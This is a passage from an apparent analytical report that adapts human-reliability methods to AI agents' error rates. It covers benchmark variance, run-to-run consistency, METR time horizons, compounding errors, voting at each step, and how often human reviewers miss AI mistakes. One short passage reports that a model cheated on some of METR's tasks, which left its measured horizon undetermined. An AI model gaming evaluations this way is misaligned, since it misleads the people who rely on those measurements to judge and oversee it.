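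*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates these two sources of variation. In its example, an agent faces one task three-quarters of the time and succeeds at it with probability 0.2. It faces another task the rest of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.35, which is far from its success rate on either task. If the mix of tasks changes, the overall rate changes too, even though the agent is the same.

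The distinction also determines how to run a test. Suppose a tester draws *M* tasks at random and runs each one *N* times. Let *ρ* be the agent's success probability on a given task and *τ*² the variance of *ρ* from task to task. The variance of the measured success rate is then:

[*τ*² + the average of *ρ*(1 − *ρ*)/*N*] / *M*

Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. In the example, *τ*² is 0.0675 and the average of *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) is 0.16. If the tester runs 50 tasks ten times each, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points. If the tester runs 500 different tasks once each, at about the same cost, it is 2.1 points. Even unlimited runs of the same 50 tasks would leave it at 3.7 points. The bank should therefore test its extraction model on the accounts of many different borrowers. These accounts also need to resemble the ones it will receive in future, because repeated runs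 can't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

An AI's error rate is in some ways easier to measure than a person's. A tester can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a person would remember the answer. Testers can therefore estimate how often the model makes errors of judgment, provided someone can say which judgments were wrong. Swain and Guttmann could not estimate such rates for people.

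A THERP HEP counts errors before anyone corrects them, whereas a benchmark usually grades an agent's finished output, after the agent has had a chance to check its own work. An analyst who lowers a benchmark error rate to account for the agent's self-checking will therefore count the same corrections twice.

### Benchmark scores as starting rates

One problem with using a model's benchmark score the way SPAR-H uses its starting rates is that the score depends on the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts'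 solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution in all of these cases, so its measured error rate fell even though its answers had not changed.

Rechecking disputed answers can only lower the model's error count, and it misses wrong answers that match a wrong key. Such matches are probably rare for long calculations with numerical results, but they could be common in office work, where an AI and the person who prepared the key may both follow the same mistaken convention.

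The remaining failure, 1 in 50, suggests an error rate of 0.02, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.11. The problem asked, in somewhat loose wording, for an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the five agents solved it, so the failure was not a random slip. The error rate of 0.02 may therefore depend more on how many such problems were in the set than on the chance of a mistake in an ordinary calculation.

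Ansari and colleagues found much larger effects when they corrected older benchmarks. The table gives error rates for GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Benchmark | Error rate before the audit (%) | Error rate after the audit (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| PHYBench | 73.5 | 9.8 |
| HLE-Physics | 52.7 | 21.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 39.0 | 12.8 |
| CritPt | 67.7 | 12.5 |

Grading caused part of the problem. PHYBench's automatic grader gave no credit for a correct formula written with its square root in the denominator instead of the numerator. On CritPt, most of the gap closed when the auditors graded the answers against their own solutions, before they changed any questions.

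The corrected rates are a fairer measure of the model's performance, but the bank could not adopt them unchanged. They apply to well-posed tasks, because the auditors discarded or repaired ambiguous questions, and no one repairs a loan officer's request before it reaches the model. If requests are often vague, the pipeline's real error rate could be well above the corrected rate, even if the model rarely makes a mistake in physics or arithmetic.

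The error rate also depends on how good a result has to be. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar software and gave partial credit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned at least 0.4 of the available credit in 83 percent of its runs, but full credit in only 26.6 percent. Its failure rate is therefore 17 percent by the first standard and 73 percent by the second. People's error rates also vary with the standard, as the meter readings showed, so a starting rate for a person or an AI is meaningless unless the standard is given with it.

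### Repeated runs of the same task

A person or an AI may do the same task twice and get it right only once. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains general assistant tasks that require browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero. Results still varied because of effects such as rounding differences in the hardware.

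The researchers measured consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Consistency was low for all models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but a broader reliability score, which also covered robustness and the quality of the models' confidence estimates, improved only slightly.

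Later results are more encouraging for at least some tasks. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on diagnosing the root causes of failures. The share of cases solved in some runs but not all was 32 to 36 percent for Luna, depending on the method, and 7 to 8 percent for Sol. The share solved at least once was 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, so most of the improvement was in consistency.

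Even the leading models differ in how consistently they succeed on the same task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on 9. A firm that can test several attempts and keep the best may prefer Opus, but one that uses the first attempt may be better off with Astra. A firm that compared only average scores would choose Opus in both cases, because it earned full credit in 26.6 percent of runs and Astra in 23.4 percent.

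Running the same task repeatedly also shows how much of the error rate is random. *GardenBench* (2026) cites 2025 work by Mehta in which agents succeeded 60 percent of the time on a single run, but only 25 percent of the time on all eight runs. If every run had an independent 60 percent chance of success, agents would succeed on all eight less than 2 percent of the time. The agents evidently succeeded almost every time on some tasks and failed often on others. Running the model again in a pipeline will therefore fix some errors and reproduce others.

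Two runs can also reach the same result through different steps. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models do 19 office-style tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The models usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they entered into the tools were less alike, at 0.69. Variation in the choice and order of tools predicted failure. Where the sequence was stable, 90 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61 percent where it was not. Variation in the details did not predict failure, since many of the differences were harmless, such as a capital letter in a name. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the distinction can still help an analyst decide which differences between logs to take seriously.

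### Conditions that act like PSFs

Several studies have varied the conditions of an AI's work one at a time, and these conditions could serve as its performance shaping factors (PSFs). Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild electronic circuits from experiments on their pins, compared results with and without guidance about a circuit's function.

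| Condition | Closest PSF for people | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording an instruction | Procedures | Large for some models, small for others (Rabanser and colleagues) |
| Ambiguous request | Procedures | Similarity of tool sequences fell from 0.89 to 0.79 (Yagubyan) |
| Guidance about the task | Procedures | Share of tasks passed in both of two runs rose from 28 to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra and stayed at 33 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 (*ChiProgramBench*) |
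| Tool failures and changed data formats | Ergonomics | Little effect on most models (Rabanser and colleagues) |
| Web search | Ergonomics | Correct answers out of 50 rose from 46 to 49 for GPT-6 Astra, stayed at 46 for Claude Opus 5.5 and fell from 26 to 21 for GLM 5.3 (Chandra and colleagues) |
| Chance to investigate over several turns | Availability of information | Share of cases that Luna never solved fell from 26 percent to between 14 and 16 percent (*Free to Look, Free to Reason*) |

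Some of these comparisons use little data. *ChiProgramBench* has only 18 tasks, and Astra's improvement is two tasks. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with and once without web search, and they consider the differences to be within the margin of error. GLM's lower score with web search came largely from a sign error early in a set of linked problems.

Wording and tool failures affect a model in nearly the opposite way one would expect them to affect people. An experienced clerk treats "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request, but may lose track of the work when the computer system fails. Illness and fatigue have no obvious counterpart in a model. An analyst who applied human PSFs to a model would probably worry about the wrong conditions.

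Like people, AI agents can run out of time. Chandra and colleagues stopped any agent that had not finished a problem within eight hours, but allowed longer for one set of linked problems. With web search, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly reached its maximum output length on one problem and gave no valid answer, although it solved the same problem without web search. IDHEAS-ECA's formula suits such cases well. Pc would be the probability of a wrong answer, and Pt would be the probability of reaching a limit before producing an answer.

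The multipliers are a greater difficulty. SPAR-H applies the same multiplier to every operator, on the assumption that trained people respond to poor conditions in broadly similar ways. AI models differ so much in how they respond to wording and guidance that a multiplier measured on one may be wrong for another. An analyst would have to measure the multiplier for each model, and it is simpler to measure the error rate directly under the conditions of the job.

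### Confident errors

A model's stated confidence could show which outputs to check, but only if it is lower when the model is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and measured two properties of the ratings. **Calibration** is how closely confidence matches the success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. **Discrimination** is the degree to which confidence is higher on successes than on failures. An agent that gets 90 percent of memos right and reports 90 percent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone choose which memos to check.

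Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. After testing, a bank could therefore use a model's average confidence to roughly estimate its error rate, but might still be unable to rely on individual confidence ratings to decide what a person should review.

Errors in the answer key affect these measurements too. Of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained mistakes or ambiguities. Excluding those tasks improved measured calibration for most models, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

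Repeating a task is another way to detect doubtful answers, but it misses errors the model makes every time. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, drew a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges, both with and without web search. A consistent answer therefore deserves more trust only if tests have shown that the model's errors on that kind of task tend to vary.

### Changes of model version

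People in a department join and leave one at a time, so its average error rate usually changes slowly. When a firm switches to a new version of a model, the error rate at a step that uses it can change the same day. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the coding agent Codex diagnosed 62 to 76 percent of cases correctly when it ran on Luna and about 87 percent when it ran on Sol. An analyst who kept using the error rate measured on Luna would overestimate Sol's by a factor of roughly two to three. A new version could also be worse at a particular step even if it is better on average.

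A model's performance may also drift between announced releases. *GardenBench* is an inexpensive test designed to detect this by giving a model the same prompts every day. The bank could similarly test its model on a fixed set of accounts with carefully checked answers, and repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

Such a test detects large changes much more easily than small ones. Suppose the current model makes an error on 3 of 600 borrowers' accounts. Its estimated error probability is 0.005, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015. If a new version makes no errors on the same 600, the difference could still be due to chance. The bank would need several thousand accounts to show an improvement of that size, and the next version may be released before the bank has collected them.

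## How errors accumulate over many steps

A long job can fail often even when each step is reliable. To find out how often, an analyst has to combine the error probabilities of the steps. The simplest way is the series rule, which engineers also apply to a chain of components that must all work.

### The series rule

Suppose a job succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the steps are independent. If step *i* has error probability *p*ᵢ, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. The chance that all steps succeed is the product of these terms, written Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), so the chance that the job fails is:

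P(failure) = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ)

If all *n* steps have the same error probability *p*, this becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows the percentage of jobs that fail.

| Error probability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18 | 63 | almost 100 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |

For 90 percent of 100-step jobs to succeed, each step's error probability can be at most about 0.1 percent. When the error probabilities of all the steps add up to a small total, that total is close to the probability that the job fails.

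The rule also gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*) / ln(1 − *p*). At a 50 percent success rate, an agent that is right on 99 percent of steps can complete 69 steps, and one that is right on 99.9 percent can complete 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark of short tasks would show this tenfold gain as an improvement of less than one percentage point.

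The steps in real pipelines have different error rates, and the worst step often causes most of the failures. If ten steps each have an error probability of 0.1 percent and an eleventh has 5 percent, the job fails about 6 percent of the time. Halving the error rate of the worst step lowers this to 3.5 percent, whereas making the other ten perfect lowers it only to 5 percent.

### What the rule assumes

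The calculation with a single *p* assumes that every error is fatal, nobody corrects errors, the steps are independent, and the error rate stays constant.

Most errors in professional work leave the result usable, such as a misspelled street name in a credit memo. If only a fifth of errors matter, a 1 percent error rate over 100 steps spoils 18 percent of jobs instead of 63 percent. An analyst who counts harmless errors will overestimate the failure rate. Corrections also lower the failure rate. If every error matters but people or the AI itself repair nine out of ten in time, the same job fails about 10 percent of the time.

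Dependence between steps can raise or lower the share of jobs that fail. If a job has 100 steps, each with a 1 percent error probability, and errors are independent, 63 percent of jobs fail. That share falls to 1 percent if the errors always occur together and rises to 100 percent if no job contains more than one error. Errors in office work probably tend to cluster, because a vague request or a poor scan affects many steps of the same job. If they do, the series rule will overestimate the number of failed jobs, although failed jobs will contain more errors on average.

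In THERP, Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure. This is cautious if any single error causes failure, but risky if failure requires two errors, as when a second valve backs up the first, because clustering makes both errors more likely to happen together.

The full series rule allows each step to have its own error rate, so a changing rate is a problem only if the analyst uses the same rate for every step. In that case, a rate measured on the early steps will make the estimate too low if errors become more frequent as the job goes on, and too high if they become less frequent.

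### A half-life for AI agents

An AI agent's work often has no fixed list of steps to count. METR, a research organization that measures AI agents' capabilities, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the **time horizon**, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may finish much faster.

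METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures time horizons. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve of success against task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 percent horizon of leading models, the task length at which they are predicted to succeed half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

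The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the series rule could explain these results. In this model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has come. If *T* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

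P(success) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of success is the same whether the analyst treats an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

The model also predicts that the horizon for any other success rate *s* is ln(*s*) / ln(0.5) times the half-life. The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the half-life. The 99 percent horizon is about 1/69 of the half-life, so an agent with a half-life of two hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of less than two minutes.

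Judging by eye, Ord found that exponential curves, which have one adjustable parameter for each agent, fit the data about as well as METR's own curves, which have two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the horizons were 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent. Their ratio is 0.25, reasonably close to the predicted 0.32.

Human results in METR's tests did not fit the half-life model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 0.4 percent. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25 percent, an arithmetical slip that makes the discrepancy look much smaller than it is. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the results also combine people of different ability, and the stronger ones account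 for more of the successes on long tasks. That alone would make the combined success rate fall more slowly than the model predicts.

### A falling hazard

Other METR results also disagreed with the model. The original paper put 80 percent horizons at roughly a fifth of 50 percent horizons, not the third the model predicted. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 14.5 hours and its 80 percent horizon at just over one hour, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The next month, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. That change is far too small to bring the ratio down to 3 to 1.

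Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task:

P(success) = (1/2)^((*t*/*T*)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and a value of 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

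Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but their predictions differ for very reliable performance. The table compares them for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours. It uses a κ of 0.6 for Hamilton's Weibull curve. For METR's curve, it uses the average slope from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

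| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| METR's curve | 24 minutes | 36 seconds | 23% |

Ord cites an even larger disagreement between the fitted curves, in which the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times shorter than METR's curve does. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates near 0.01 percent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. A bank that needs 99 percent reliability therefore has to measure the failure rate on tasks of the length it intends to assign, since it can't work out an error probability from a published 50 percent horizon.

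Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant. A falling hazard therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes steadier as it works. METR's results for GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, suggest that the differences in difficulty are large. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm may therefore predict failures better by sorting tasks by type than by sorting them by length.

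### How well human time measures a task

The half-life model assumes that the chance of failure is the same for each minute of human work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the link between human time and difficulty for AI on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. An agent can thus extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under the half-life model's assumption, an agent that succeeds on 98 percent of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 74 percent of 30-minute tasks, but Fithian's results suggest a much smaller drop.

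In some fields, a task's length may not predict failure well. When METR compared different kinds of work, it excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. A firm could apply the same test to its own records before using task length to predict errors.

When measuring task length, METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could work on them in parallel. The series rule still applies if a customer needs every answer to be right. At 99 percent accuracy per problem, the chance of getting all 1,000 right is about 1 in 23,000.

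### The latest time horizons

METR has barely enough long tasks to measure the newest models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

In June, METR could not settle on a 50 percent horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to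 measure.

The rate of improvement is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

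Horizons may be much shorter for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use at the two companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but the extrapolation could also account for part of the gap.

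### Errors that lead to more errors

METR's tasks test several abilities at once, so a failure on a long task could come from a bad plan or from a slip in carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

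All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5 percent per turn to cause that decline, far above the rate on the first turn.

The total stays wrong after one mistake, so the researchers also measured whether each update was correct given the model's previous total. This separates new errors from errors carried over from earlier steps, much as an HRA analyst separates an extraction error from its reappearance in the draft. New errors became more frequent as the task went on.

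To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Two effects appeared:

- Some models did worse after 100 turns even when all the earlier answers were correct. The length of the record was enough to cause errors. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, hardly suffered from this problem.
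- Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It affected the largest models too, perhaps because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, avoided the second problem. Qwen3's thinking versions were as accurate on turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was full of errors as when it was correct. Removing the earlier turns helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

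Self-conditioning affects the series rule less than one might expect. If any error ruins the job, the job has failed before self-conditioning adds more errors. The appropriate *p* is the error rate on steps that follow a correct record, so an analyst who averages over entire long runs will overestimate the failure rate. The extra errors matter more when someone can repair the work, because a reviewer who expects one wrong figure in a memo may have to find a dozen.

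The researchers also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the series rule, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions. The rule fits imperfectly, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one after another. The task is artificial and the models date from 2025, but the researchers also found self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks.

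### Voting at every step

Correcting each step before the next one begins can also keep errors from accumulating. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

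Their system, MAKER, used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so earlier errors could not influence it through a long record. The system collected answers for each move until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If the model is right with probability *q*, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, the vote is right with probability:

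P(correct vote) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^*k*]

Suppose the model makes one error in 1,000 moves. If it gives a single answer per move, it has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. If it answers each move repeatedly until one answer leads by two votes, its chance is about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The researchers chose a lead of three, and the system made all the moves correctly.

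The formula assumes that errors on different attempts are independent. In a preliminary test, two runs on 10,000 random moves never went wrong on the same move. But in the full run, some moves were harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had found that answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) were wrong around 10 percent of the time, so they discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and asked again. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong.

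Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the model is right 40 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of success to 23 percent. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies ideas from error-correcting codes to groups of agents, treats MAKER as an example of the general principle that splitting up a task and checking each part can keep the overall error rate near zero. It does not extend this result to agents that debate one another, because their arguments can be persuasive but wrong.

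The timing of the vote matters too. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on the final answer only slightly increased the length of the addition task that models could complete. With a 1 percent error rate per step, only about 1 run in 23,000 is entirely correct after 1,000 steps, so the correct answer will rarely be among those voted on.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every position has one correct next move, and a computer can instantly check whether two answers match. By contrast, two drafts of a legal argument will almost never match word for word, so someone would have to judge whether they say the same thing. An ordinary program could also solve the puzzle without a language model.

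Extracting figures is the part of the bank's pipeline most like the puzzle. Suppose a memo needs 100 figures and the model misreads an average of 1 percent of them. If the errors are random, requiring a lead of two votes reduces the share of memos with a wrong figure from 63 percent to about 1 percent. If the errors come from smudged digits that the model misreads every time, voting does not help. The bank can tell which case applies by running the model twice on accounts with known answers. Both runs would misread the same figure about once in 10,000 figures if the errors are random, and about once in 100 if they repeat.

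## Recovery: how often errors are caught

Running a model again does not fix an error it makes every time, so someone or something else, usually a person, has to catch it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

HRA treats recovery as a multiplication:

P(unrecovered error) = error probability × miss probability

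In the diesel generator example, where an inspector checks a technician's work, the probability of an uncaught failure is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. The inspector catches nine-tenths of the failures. To get the same result without an inspector, the technician would have to fail one-tenth as often. The calculation depends heavily on the miss probability, and an office that has never tested its reviewers does not know what theirs is.

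### The checker in THERP

The NRC Handbook gives miss probabilities for people who check someone else's work:

| Type of check | Miss probability |
|---|---:|
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine, without written materials | 0.20 |
| One of a kind, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on, with special measurements | 0.01 |

The bounds are wide, from 0.05 to 0.5 for a routine check with a checklist and from 0.10 to 0.9 for one without. The figures also apply only to errors that the checker can see directly, without interpretation. Swain and Guttmann advise giving people little or no credit for checking their own work.

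Swain and Guttmann had no data on checkers in nuclear plants. They kept the miss probability of 0.10 from WASH-1400 because they had found no reason to change it. They doubled it for routine checks without written materials, and halved it for one-of-a-kind checks because a break in routine makes people more alert. They drew support from their experience in weapons production and from studies of industrial inspectors, who had found between 30 and 90 percent of defects. Those inspectors therefore had miss probabilities of 0.1 to 0.7, and the 0.10 figure matches the best of them. Swain and Guttmann argued that checkers in a nuclear plant are less passive than inspectors on an assembly line and usually look for better-defined signals.

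The inspectors found the fewest defects when no more than 1 percent of items were defective, when they took no active part in the work, and when each item could have several kinds of defect. In one experiment, experienced inspectors in electronics assembly found only 45 percent of defects on a first inspection, even though they knew it was an experiment and saw it as a challenge. An analyst who reviews credit memos from a good model faces similar conditions, because errors are rare, the task is mostly reading, and a memo can be wrong in many ways. The inspection studies therefore suggest that the analyst's miss probability is closer to 0.5 than to 0.1.

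Swain and Guttmann knew of no case where a check made the original worker careless enough to cancel its benefit, though some people argue that this happens. If the reviewer misses an error with probability 0.1, the worker would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit. If that probability is 0.5, twice as many would be enough, so the objection is more serious where reviewers miss many errors.

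### Checks in name only

The table applies only to checks that people carry out. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own procedures, then read the meter on the torque wrench as an assembler tightened a part. Instead, he asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler told him, then tightened the part while looking at the inspector, not the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who gave this check the usual credit for catching 90 percent of errors would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten.

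The Handbook also estimates how often people fail to follow such rules. The probability is 0.001 for failing to start a required check, 0.01 for failing to carry out a policy when nobody is checking, and 0.3 for failing to use written maintenance procedures. It is 0.5 for failing to use a checklist properly, where proper use means ticking off each step before starting the next. Several reviewers of the draft considered even 0.5 too optimistic.

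If *d* is the probability that someone does the check properly and *m* is the miss probability of a proper check, the overall miss probability is:

1 − *d* × (1 − *m*)

This assumes that an improper check catches nothing. With *d* at 0.5 and *m* at 0.1, the overall miss probability is 0.55. The bank could get an upper limit for *d* from its computer logs by counting how often the analyst opened the borrower's accounts before approving a memo.

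An analyst should count a flagged error as recovered only after someone has corrected it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error correction in a US food assistance program, assuming that AI flags 80 percent of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80 percent of those, so 64 percent get fixed. If reviewers corrected only 60 percent of the flagged errors, the share would fall to 48 percent. In simulations where people reviewed only the cases AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate at this lower correction rate, compared with 21 if reviewers corrected every flagged error.

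### How often people catch an AI's errors

Asking reviewers how they would respond to a wrong output is a poor way to estimate a miss probability. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a study of pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. A better method is to give reviewers outputs with known errors and count how many they correct. Three medical experiments did something close to this.

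The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, the study most similar to reviewing a memo. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of them, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. In a survey, 90 percent of the participants called the drafts trustworthy.

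*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

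*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of the three. Its 48 participants, more than a third of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but set its actual accuracy to 90, 60, 50 and 0 percent in successive blocks of ten sounds. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they answered, while the others answered first and could then revise. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong final answer was an AI error that the participant had failed to correct.

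The table shows how often participants gave a wrong final answer when the AI was wrong.

| Task | Reviewers | Miss probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Replies to patients | Primary care physicians | 0.67 |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 0.80 |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 0.75 |
| Mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 0.55 |
| Heart sounds, last block | Participants who saw the AI's answer first | 0.35 |
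| Heart sounds, last block | Participants who answered first | 0.48 |

These miss rates are all well above THERP's 0.10 for a routine check. If the bank's model makes an error in 2 percent of memos, THERP's figure implies that 0.2 percent of signed memos would be wrong. That would rise to 1.3 percent if analysts missed the same share of errors as the primary care physicians did.

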